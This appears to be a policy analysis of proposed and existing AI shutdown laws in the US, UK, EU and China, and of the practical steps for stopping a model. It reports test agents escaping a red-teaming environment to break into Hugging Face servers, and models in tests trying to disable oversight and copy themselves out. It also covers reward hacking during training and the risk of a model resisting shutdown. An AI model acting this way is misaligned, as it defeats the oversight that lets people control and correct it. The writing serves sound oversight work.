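OpenAI would almost certainly have been a covered entity because of the models it sells, but it is less certain that its duty would have extended to the unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. However, that condition is part of the definition of a covered entity, not of covered technology. On a broader reading, a company that qualifies because of one model must be able to stop every model, released or not, that cost it more than $100 million in computing power.

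A greater obstacle is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense, because developers would probably test less if they had to report every failure they provoked and risked a shutdown order each time. But the break-in began in a test of this kind, and OpenAI could have argued that everything the agents did was part of the test.

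In reply, the government could have pointed out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once the agents had escaped. Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. This seems the better reading, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company facing a shutdown could dispute it in court.

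Even without the exclusion, the government would have had to decide which kind of incident had occurred. A loss-of-control scenario fits best, since the agents escaped their restrictions without permission. OpenAI might have replied that it had told the models to attack computer systems, so it intended their goal. But it had not intended them to attack Hugging Face. Congress could avoid most of this dispute by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

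If the Secretary had been able to act, an order to stop inference could have halted the agents, but an order to end customers' access would not have.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

The same day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It deals mainly with transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

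The FRONTIER Act would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute to the harm in one of several ways, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

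Commerce could therefore stop a model before it hurt anyone, whereas Homeland Security could act under H.R. 9917 only after a covered incident had occurred. But Commerce could not respond to a small incident unless something much worse seemed likely to follow. For the Hugging Face agents, the Secretary would have had to show that their escape could lead to harm on the required scale. The Act would have avoided the dispute over unreleased models because it explicitly covers internal use. It also applies to any developer that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue.

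The FRONTIER Act provides for narrower orders, which could apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. An order would have to state the criteria for ending the restriction and describe any corrective action that could remove the risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

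In the first weeks, though, a developer would have less access to the courts under the FRONTIER Act than under H.R. 9917. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the hearing would take place within the Commerce Department, and a decision could take 30 days. A company that thought an order was clearly mistaken might prefer H.R. 9917 for the first month and the FRONTIER Act after that. The FRONTIER Act's fines reach $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

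The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act mentions no duty to build a shutdown capability. The Act would authorize officials to stop a model and leave the technical means to each developer. H.R. 9917 could add that duty, but the two bills conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the Act's emergency section, and H.R. 9917 does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order by arguing that the order was really based on such a risk.

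### Anthropic's draft and the need for a judge

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page text was unfinished and did not name the company (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). But *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated Anthropic's existing policy ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

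Under this draft, no official could stop a model without a judge's approval. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The thresholds resemble the FRONTIER Act's: more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. According to Rijo, a single court in Washington would hear these cases and could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

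The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department, and would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports both provisions critically. The requirement to consider an order's harm would fill a gap in H.R. 9917's proportionality test. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

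Of the three procedures, prior approval by a judge offers the best protection against a careless order, but it is also the slowest. If agents were already attacking other companies, the department would have to assemble a technical case, file it and convince a judge who might never have dealt with such a system. Judges can act within a day when the evidence is simple, but predictions of what a model will do next are rarely simple.

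The draft would also prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model, and would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argues that the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. Hashim attributes the design to Anthropic's treatment by "a capricious executive branch", but says the draft has useful provisions on security and on models that escape containment. After several days of criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

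### The sponsors' case

Lieu and Moran argue that the law should ensure that AI models can be shut down and set a clear procedure for ordering a shutdown. Lieu's office complains that in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. With a statute written for this purpose, a company would at least know which official can act, what that official must find and how to appeal.

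However, H.R. 9917 probably would not have authorized the June action. According to Anthropic, as quoted by Roll Call, the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. A weakness that people discovered in a model does not match any of the four kinds of covered incident. The press release nonetheless presents the bill as an answer to both the June case and the Hugging Face break-in.

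Some endorsers also describe a broader power than the bill contains. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions a credible risk only in describing the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those tests are a good reason to want a shutdown capability before a deployed model tries the same thing, although they would not be covered incidents.

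Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared shutdown mechanisms to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicted that developers who could stop their agents would release products sooner and win more customers. If that is right, most companies will build good mechanisms without a law, and the legal requirement will matter mainly for those that skimp on safety. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group concerned about human extinction from superintelligent AI, supported the bill as a first step.

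The press release also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is evidence that voters support the duty on developers, but it does not show whether they want the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown.

### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. In August, Lieu had urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill* (2026). In November, he told Bloomberg Government that the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January, would be long enough to pass it. If the bill does not pass by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will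 have to reintroduce it.

Lieu will have more influence in the new Congress because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18. The competing bills may also change by then. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised bill text had followed, and that Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

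## Shutdown duties in Britain, the European Union and China

The American bills put the duty to prepare for a shutdown mainly on the company that develops or sells a model. A proposal in the British Parliament would put it on the companies that run data centers. The European Union and China already have laws that let officials take AI models or services off the market, but neither requires the developer of a general-purpose model to build in a way to shut it down.

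### New clause 12

The British proposal is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the rules for protecting the computer networks behind essential services. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed it as new clause 12. ControlAI, the campaign group that also supports the AI Kill Switch Act, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal. By early June 2026, eleven other MPs had signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

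Under the clause in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), the government could make regulations that let the Secretary of State, as a last resort, order a data center to close or to turn off particular AI systems running in it. The clause would not grant these powers itself, and the government could leave it unused. If the government did create the powers, it would also have to impose duties on data center operators.

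Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey a direction and to maintain a secure channel through which the Secretary of State could reach them. They would also have to hold regular emergency exercises to check that they could receive a direction safely and carry it out, and to complete a review before restarting. Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offense. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires such exercises, which could reveal that nobody answers the secure line at night or that staff cannot tell a real order from a forged one.

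The powers would apply in an "AI security or operational emergency", which has three elements. First, something must have compromised the security or operation of a network that the bill protects. Second, an AI system must have caused or contributed to the compromise, whether the system acted autonomously or a person was using it. Third, the compromise must pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The Secretary of State would need only reasonable grounds to believe that all three elements were present.

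This trigger is harder to meet than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which could cover an agent that deletes a software test. It allows action once the compromise has happened, but before any catastrophe. New clause 12 leaves the minister to interpret words such as "large-scale" and "severe", whereas the FRONTIER Act sets numerical thresholds for harm.

The trigger excludes some serious dangers. The powers would not apply if a model helped someone design a biological weapon without compromising any network. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a developer's laboratory might fall outside the definition, even if it did great damage.

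Once an emergency existed, the clause would do little to limit the Secretary of State's response. It does not require the Secretary of State to try stopping a single AI system before closing a whole data center, to consult anyone, or to consider who depends on the facility. The AI Kill Switch Act at least requires that an order be proportionate.

Most of the safeguards would apply after the Secretary of State gives a direction. Within seven days, the minister would have to send Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for its equivalent report. A minister who expects to defend a shutdown in public within days has a reason to keep it narrow, although a debate could not by itself reverse the direction.

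The High Court could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones and order compensation. Compensation is unusual among these proposals, and the possibility of having to pay it would give the government a financial reason for restraint. But the right to apply to the court is attached to a separate set of enforcement powers, which the Secretary of State could use on suspicion that an operator had broken the rules or was about to. Read literally, the clause would let an operator facing enforcement action seek compensation, but not one that obeyed a shutdown direction at once. An operator that obeyed could still ask for judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions, but English courts seldom award damages in such cases.

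The enforcement powers include closing premises and turning systems off, and the clause does not clearly limit them to emergencies. An operator suspected of skipping its drills might face closure even if there was no immediate danger. The drafters probably did not intend this, since the same list refers to controlling the risk from an AI emergency, but the regulations would need to rule it out.

### Closing a building to stop a model

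A data center usually serves many customers, so closing one to stop a single model would also take unrelated websites, company records and public services offline. Members of Parliament gave figures on British cloud use in a Commons debate on June 16, 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 percent of the British public cloud market. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, said that about 55 percent of central government organizations had more than 60 percent of their systems in the cloud.

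Closing a large cloud facility could therefore cause the large-scale disruption to essential services that the clause is meant to prevent. Cloud companies can often move work to another site, but only if the customer has arranged it and the other site has room. The problem is smaller for a data center that only trains and runs AI models.

Operators also differ in how selectively they can shut down computing. A cloud company can usually suspend one customer's machines, a capability SB 1047 would have required of computing cluster operators. A company that rents out space, power and cooling may have no access to its tenants' software, so it could cut off a tenant's electricity or network connection without knowing which model was running. The clause requires whatever equipment is "necessary for compliance". If the regulations defined compliance as closing the site, the cheapest way to comply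 would be to install a master switch, and the government would then be unable to shut down only part of a site in an emergency.

Closing a data center can be too narrow as well as too broad, because it stops only the copies of a model running there. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, notes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. If an American company served British users from Virginia, directing a London data center to close would not interrupt the service. It also would not stop AI agents from attacking British networks from abroad.

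Like SB 1047's duty on computing clusters, the approach has the advantage that an operator can stop an open-weight copy when the developer cannot. It would also work when the developer is foreign and uncooperative. Sobel similarly argued in the debate that having data centers in Britain allows the government to regulate them.

### The bill in Parliament

The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Commons completed its work on June 16, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The bill went to the House of Lords the next day without new clause 12.

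The June debate took place shortly after the US order against Anthropic's models. Onwurah cited the order as evidence that foreign decisions could derail the British government's digital plans. Another speaker described hundreds of buses in Norway and Denmark that turned out to contain Chinese kill switches. These MPs worried more about other countries' power to turn off technology in Britain than about the lack of a British switch.

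Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the proposal in the Lords in September. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, his amendment would have given the government emergency powers over AI systems and data centers, and he called these powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. Peers were then considering the bill in Grand Committee, where there are no votes and one objection blocks an amendment.

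It was unclear whether the bill covered AI models. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records that Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services. They wanted to find out whether the existing definition included large language models and AI agents.

Judging by its own amendments, the government resisted a dedicated shutdown power because it preferred general national security powers that it could adapt to different technologies. The bill already allowed the Secretary of State to give directions to regulated companies in the interests of national security. Such a direction might be able to require a data center to disconnect a customer. If so, new clause 12 would mainly have added the duty to prepare.

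The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) sets out a further government proposal for "vendor-related directions". These would let the Secretary of State order an organization that provides or supports essential services to stop using, disable or modify a supplier's product, wherever in the world the supplier is based. For example, a minister could order electricity companies to disconnect a foreign AI model from their networks while everyone else continued to use it.

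Such a direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. The Secretary of State would normally have to consult the organization and the supplier first, give reasons and publish a notice, though national security could justify an exception to any of these requirements. The government also proposed applying the bill's provisions on reviewing, varying and revoking directions. The proposal is more careful than new clause 12 in these respects. But it would protect the networks that use a model and leave the model itself running, so it would be little help against an agent attacking those networks from outside.

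Ministers were also open to some powers over AI. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on September 4 that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On October 19 the government proposed an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow.

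Smith describes the October amendment as much broader, with powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalize those that refuse. Smith also complains that the government introduced it so late that Parliament had only one real opportunity to examine it. Neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown, but officials could use inspections to learn which developers were able to carry one out.

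The Lords defeated the government twice in October, on regular reviews of the legislation and on a register of hostile foreign powers. Neither vote concerned a shutdown power. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on November 24.

### The stop function in the EU's AI Act

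The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a different kind of shutdown duty. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices.

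The provider must build these oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the organization using the system to implement. That organization must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the national regulator.

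Article 14 imposes the narrowest shutdown duty discussed here. If a company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, the article requires a way to stop the tool but not the underlying model, which continues to serve everyone else. The tool must also halt in a safe state, because an abrupt halt can be dangerous in some systems, such as those that control machinery. But if a model shared by thousands of applications had a fault, stopping each application separately would be slow.

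Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and a year later to AI in regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. National regulators can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the procedure resembles an ordinary product recall and allows the provider up to 15 working days to comply.

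### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Separate rules govern general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. For restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Although these are called requests, a provider that refuses one can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover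 or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The procedure gives providers some protection. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. They can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

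Article 93 lets officials order a shutdown but doesn't require developers to build in the ability to carry one out. This may matter less for a withdrawal from the European market than it did when the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, because blocking a country is much easier than checking each user's nationality. Companies already control where they offer their models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, compared with the United States.

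Article 93's weakness is its focus on the market. It does not expressly let the Commission halt a training run or a developer's internal use of a model, and a model withdrawn in Europe could keep running elsewhere.

The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, does not specifically require a shutdown mechanism or any test of how quickly one works. The code is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It lists the loss of humans' ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model as one of those risks. Companies that sign must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing a model if the risk is too high. A company could include a shutdown mechanism among its safeguards.

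### China's framework and its binding rules

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from a national standards committee on cybersecurity (TC260). The first edition, in September 2024, advised organizations in key sectors to be able to switch quickly to human or conventional methods if an AI system failed. The second edition, in September 2025, focused more on loss of control and recommended emergency cut-off measures, similar to circuit breakers, for extreme situations.

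The framework is not binding, sets no penalties and gives no official the power to order a shutdown. Its recommendations could still become obligations, because Chinese regulators often rely on the committee's work. For example, TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI became a benchmark for companies that had to register their services with the government.

China's binding rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must take steps such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the user's access. These graduated measures mainly address content and misuse, not a model that escapes control.

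Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious, without having to show that a catastrophe is imminent. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block access or take other technical measures. The rules, including the suspension power, do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public in mainland China.

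Chinese regulators have broad authority to suspend AI services offered to the public. A provider can seek administrative review of a suspension and then sue, but the Communist Party leads both the courts and the regulators. China also recommends that developers and users prepare for an emergency, but the recommendation so far has no legal force.

### Comparing the duties and powers

| Law or proposal | Who must build | What must be stoppable | Who may order a stop | Who reviews the order |
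|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters | Training and operation of models the developer controls; a large customer's computing resources | A court, if the Attorney General sued | Higher courts |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Companies with high revenue from costly AI models they offer to others | Inference, user access, accounts and the technology as a whole | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary, on petition; the D.C. Circuit |
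| UK new clause 12 (proposed) | Data center operators | Data centers and widely available AI systems running in them | Secretary of State, if regulations granted the power | High Court, expressly for enforcement action; Parliament may debate the direction |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems, with some measures left to users | The individual high-risk system | The person overseeing it; national regulators can order withdrawal | National courts |
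| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | No one | No built-in capability required; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | European Commission | EU courts |
| China's framework (advisory) and Interim Measures (binding) | No one is legally required to build a cut-off; the framework recommends it | Under the binding rules, illegal output and a lawbreaking user's access | Regulators can suspend public services for violations | Administrative review, then the courts |

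## What stopping a model involves

SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act both list things that a developer must be able to stop, but Perez notes that neither specifies in what order. Order matters a great deal at a chemical plant, which holds material at high pressure and temperature. Cutting the power abruptly can release that material, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set sequence. A developer can usually cut off a chatbot mid-sentence without danger, but abruptly stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records from one system to another could do harm.

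A developer fully shuts down a model it hosts in roughly the following steps. Someone with the authority to stop the model decides to do so and sends a command that others can verify. Staff identify every running copy from a list that has to exist already, because nobody can compile one from scratch in an hour. The service refuses new requests, and staff end the requests and agent tasks already in progress. They stop internal use, halt any training at a checkpoint, secure the weights and check that nothing is still running. In an emergency, they would do several of these things at once.

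### Deciding and sending the command

A developer needs someone available at any hour who can decide to shut a model down. SB 1047 would have made senior staff responsible for carrying out the safety protocol, including its conditions for a full shutdown, but it did not require any of them to be on call. If only the chief executive can approve a shutdown, the model may keep running while they are on a plane, but letting any engineer stop it means that one misread alert could take thousands of businesses offline. One compromise is to let any two people on a short list stop the model together.

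Whoever receives a shutdown command must be able to check that it is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had adopted the owner's display name. Perez argues that the means of authenticating and carrying out a command should be independent of the agent. The recipient must also check that the sender is authorized to order that particular action, since an employee who can suspend one customer might not be allowed to stop the whole model. The command channel also needs protection. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, a CyberScoop opinion article against the bill, warns that attackers would try to exploit any built-in switch.

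This step can also fail if the developer's messaging or login software depends on the model, because stopping the model may then cut staff off from one another partway through. A printed list of phone numbers would help.

### Finding every copy

Many copies of a popular model run at once in several data centers, and automated systems start and stop copies as demand changes. A useful inventory of these copies therefore has to update automatically. It should record each copy's version and location, the company operating the machine, and the person who can stop that copy.

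The inventory must include derivatives of the model. Customers often fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, and the resulting version may have its own name and address, so it can keep running after the original has stopped. A smaller model trained to imitate the original's answers is harder to classify. It is not a copy, so SB 1047 would probably not have covered it, but it may have the same dangerous ability.

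Some copies of a model run on other companies' clouds. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as directly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on models in use, points out that the company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for customers. In that case, the developer may need the cloud company's help to stop the model. The two companies should agree in their contract who at the cloud company will act, how quickly, and on whose instructions.

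Perez found no law that requires companies sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but the purpose is to help the provider comply with the Act. Without a legal duty, companies have to cooperate voluntarily. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and organizations that register domain names worked together to contain it, but one participant later said the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would quit. Perez proposes that every company whose help would be needed to stop a model agree to a binding plan before the model goes into use.

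A developer has even less control over copies on a government's own systems. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic undisputedly has no backdoor access to its models inside national security systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A safeguard in Claude Gov scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. Anthropic had told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

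Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had also put models on classified networks and in the National Laboratories, and had built custom models for national security customers. The inventory could list all of these, but Anthropic might not be able to tell which were running.

SB 1047 required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, so Anthropic could probably have completed a "full" shutdown while the Pentagon's copies kept running. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such express limit. If the Secretary's rule covered the Pentagon's copies, Anthropic might have to build remote access into them, and the Pentagon had treated supposed access of this kind as a security risk. It would be more practical for the government to operate its own switch and tell the developer when it had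 used it.

To shut down a stolen copy of a model, someone would first have to find the machines running it. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments could track chip shipments with existing technology. They judge that no functional prototypes exist for two tools that would help more, chips that verify their own location and models that run only on particular hardware.

Perez also discusses proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorization. These could eventually cut off a thief, but whoever controlled the renewals could also stop lawful users by letting their authorization lapse.

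### Closing the service to customers

Refusing new requests is the easiest part, since the developer can set the gateway that receives them to reject those for one model. The developer needs a single control that covers the app, the API and any partner's cloud, and an error message that customers' software can recognize. Without a clear message, the software may treat the refusal as a temporary fault and resend the request repeatedly, which can overload the developer's other models.

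Closing the gateway does not stop requests that have already passed through it. Some developers sell a cheaper service in which customers submit large batches of requests and collect the answers up to a day later. The model would keep answering these unless staff also cleared the queue. Some services also automatically send requests to a related model when the first is unavailable, so customers will keep receiving dangerous answers if both models have the same fault.

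### Agents and unfinished work

A chatbot usually answers within a minute or so, and the developer can often let it finish. Agents can work for hours. An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's instructions, such as a request to send an email, using passwords and connections the program holds. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent, none of which is enough to stop everything.

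| Where to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server running the program | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The program, if someone or something starts it elsewhere |
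| The servers running the model | Model developer | The program and the actions it has already requested |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls cover acquisition and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Effects on other systems |

The developer usually controls only the model's output and the servers running the model. When the model stops responding, a customer's program may wait, retry, crash halfway through a task or, if its designers allowed for it, switch to another company's model. Customers therefore need prompt notice and their own way to halt the program and revoke its passwords. Some will not know they are affected. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that companies, especially larger ones, do not always know when a supplier has turned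 on AI functions in their systems.

An agent's emails, orders, payments and changes to databases remain after the model stops, and tasks it scheduled on other systems may still run. Perez recommends building a delay into certain risky actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Perez also wants institutions to keep copies of essential records where an agent cannot reach them. A log of the agent's actions, also kept out of its reach, would help people find and cancel whatever it left pending.

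A developer needs two ways to end a task. In a controlled stop, an agent that is transferring hospital records, for example, finishes moving the current record or restores the old one, and then halts. This protects the hospital, but if the agent itself is the danger, the delay gives it time to do more harm. In that case an immediate stop is better, even though people will have to repair the half-finished work. A capable model might also interfere with its own shutdown, so neither kind of stop should depend on the model's cooperation.

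### Internal use and training

Employees often use a model on research machines that the public gateway does not cover. Some of them may be testing it with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The inventory has to include these machines, and the developer needs a way to withdraw employees' access and end the jobs they have started. Exempting the engineers investigating the fault would be sensible, but SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown had no such exception.

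OpenAI took a narrower step in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was developing. The company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. At that threshold, OpenAI commits to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Perez, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. Development continued, so this would not have counted as a full shutdown under SB 1047.

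A large training run uses thousands of chips working together. To stop it cleanly, staff save a checkpoint and end the job. They also have to disable any software that restarts the job after a chip fails, or the run may resume. If they cannot wait for a new checkpoint, they can fall back on the last one, but resuming from it means repeating the training done since it was saved. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests keeping large runs in specific data centers and setting up a direct line to the cloud operator, who could physically shut down the hardware at the developer's request.

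Late in training, a model often practices tasks with tools and receives rewards for good results. Agents can be active during this stage, so staff may need to cut off the agents' access to tools before taking the time to save a checkpoint.

Developers already interrupt training when something goes wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model in February, after finding that the model was earning rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It had also frozen some training environments in April. Perez notes that the company disclosed neither step at the time. Outsiders therefore had no chance to check how quickly or completely it interrupted the training.

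### Securing the weights and confirming the stop

Once the copies have stopped, the developer has to prevent anyone from restarting them while preserving the model. It withdraws permission to load the weights, keeps at least one intact copy in secure storage and clears the weights from the machines that were running the model. Staff may leave many usable copies behind if they forget those machines, but they could also clear too much and delete the copy they meant to keep.

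Investigators will also need the logs to find out what the model did. Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy or corrupt them, so staff should copy them elsewhere before turning off the machines, preferably continuously during normal operation. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't specify that a company must preserve the weights and telemetry before stopping the machines.

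The last step is to confirm that no copy of the model is still running. The developer checks each entry in the inventory and asks every partner for written confirmation. This should catch a listed copy that someone forgot to stop. To find an unlisted copy, the developer has to look for signs such as chips drawing power when they should be idle, unexplained network traffic or a cloud bill that has not fallen.

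The EU AI Act requires companies to tell one another and the regulator about a dangerous system, but Perez finds that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The AI Kill Switch Act is stronger here because the company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the Department of Homeland Security must verify this. An inspector who relied on the company's inventory would miss any copies of the model that the company had missed, so the department would also need access to billing and traffic records.

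### What a legal duty would add

Developers already do part of this routinely. They limit how fast customers can send requests, suspend accounts that break the rules and retire old models, usually after weeks or months of notice. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models in use and found that major providers already ran the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But this rating measures whether the technology is available, not whether it covers everything or withstands attack. Ansari also assumed that the company running the model would cooperate, and judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

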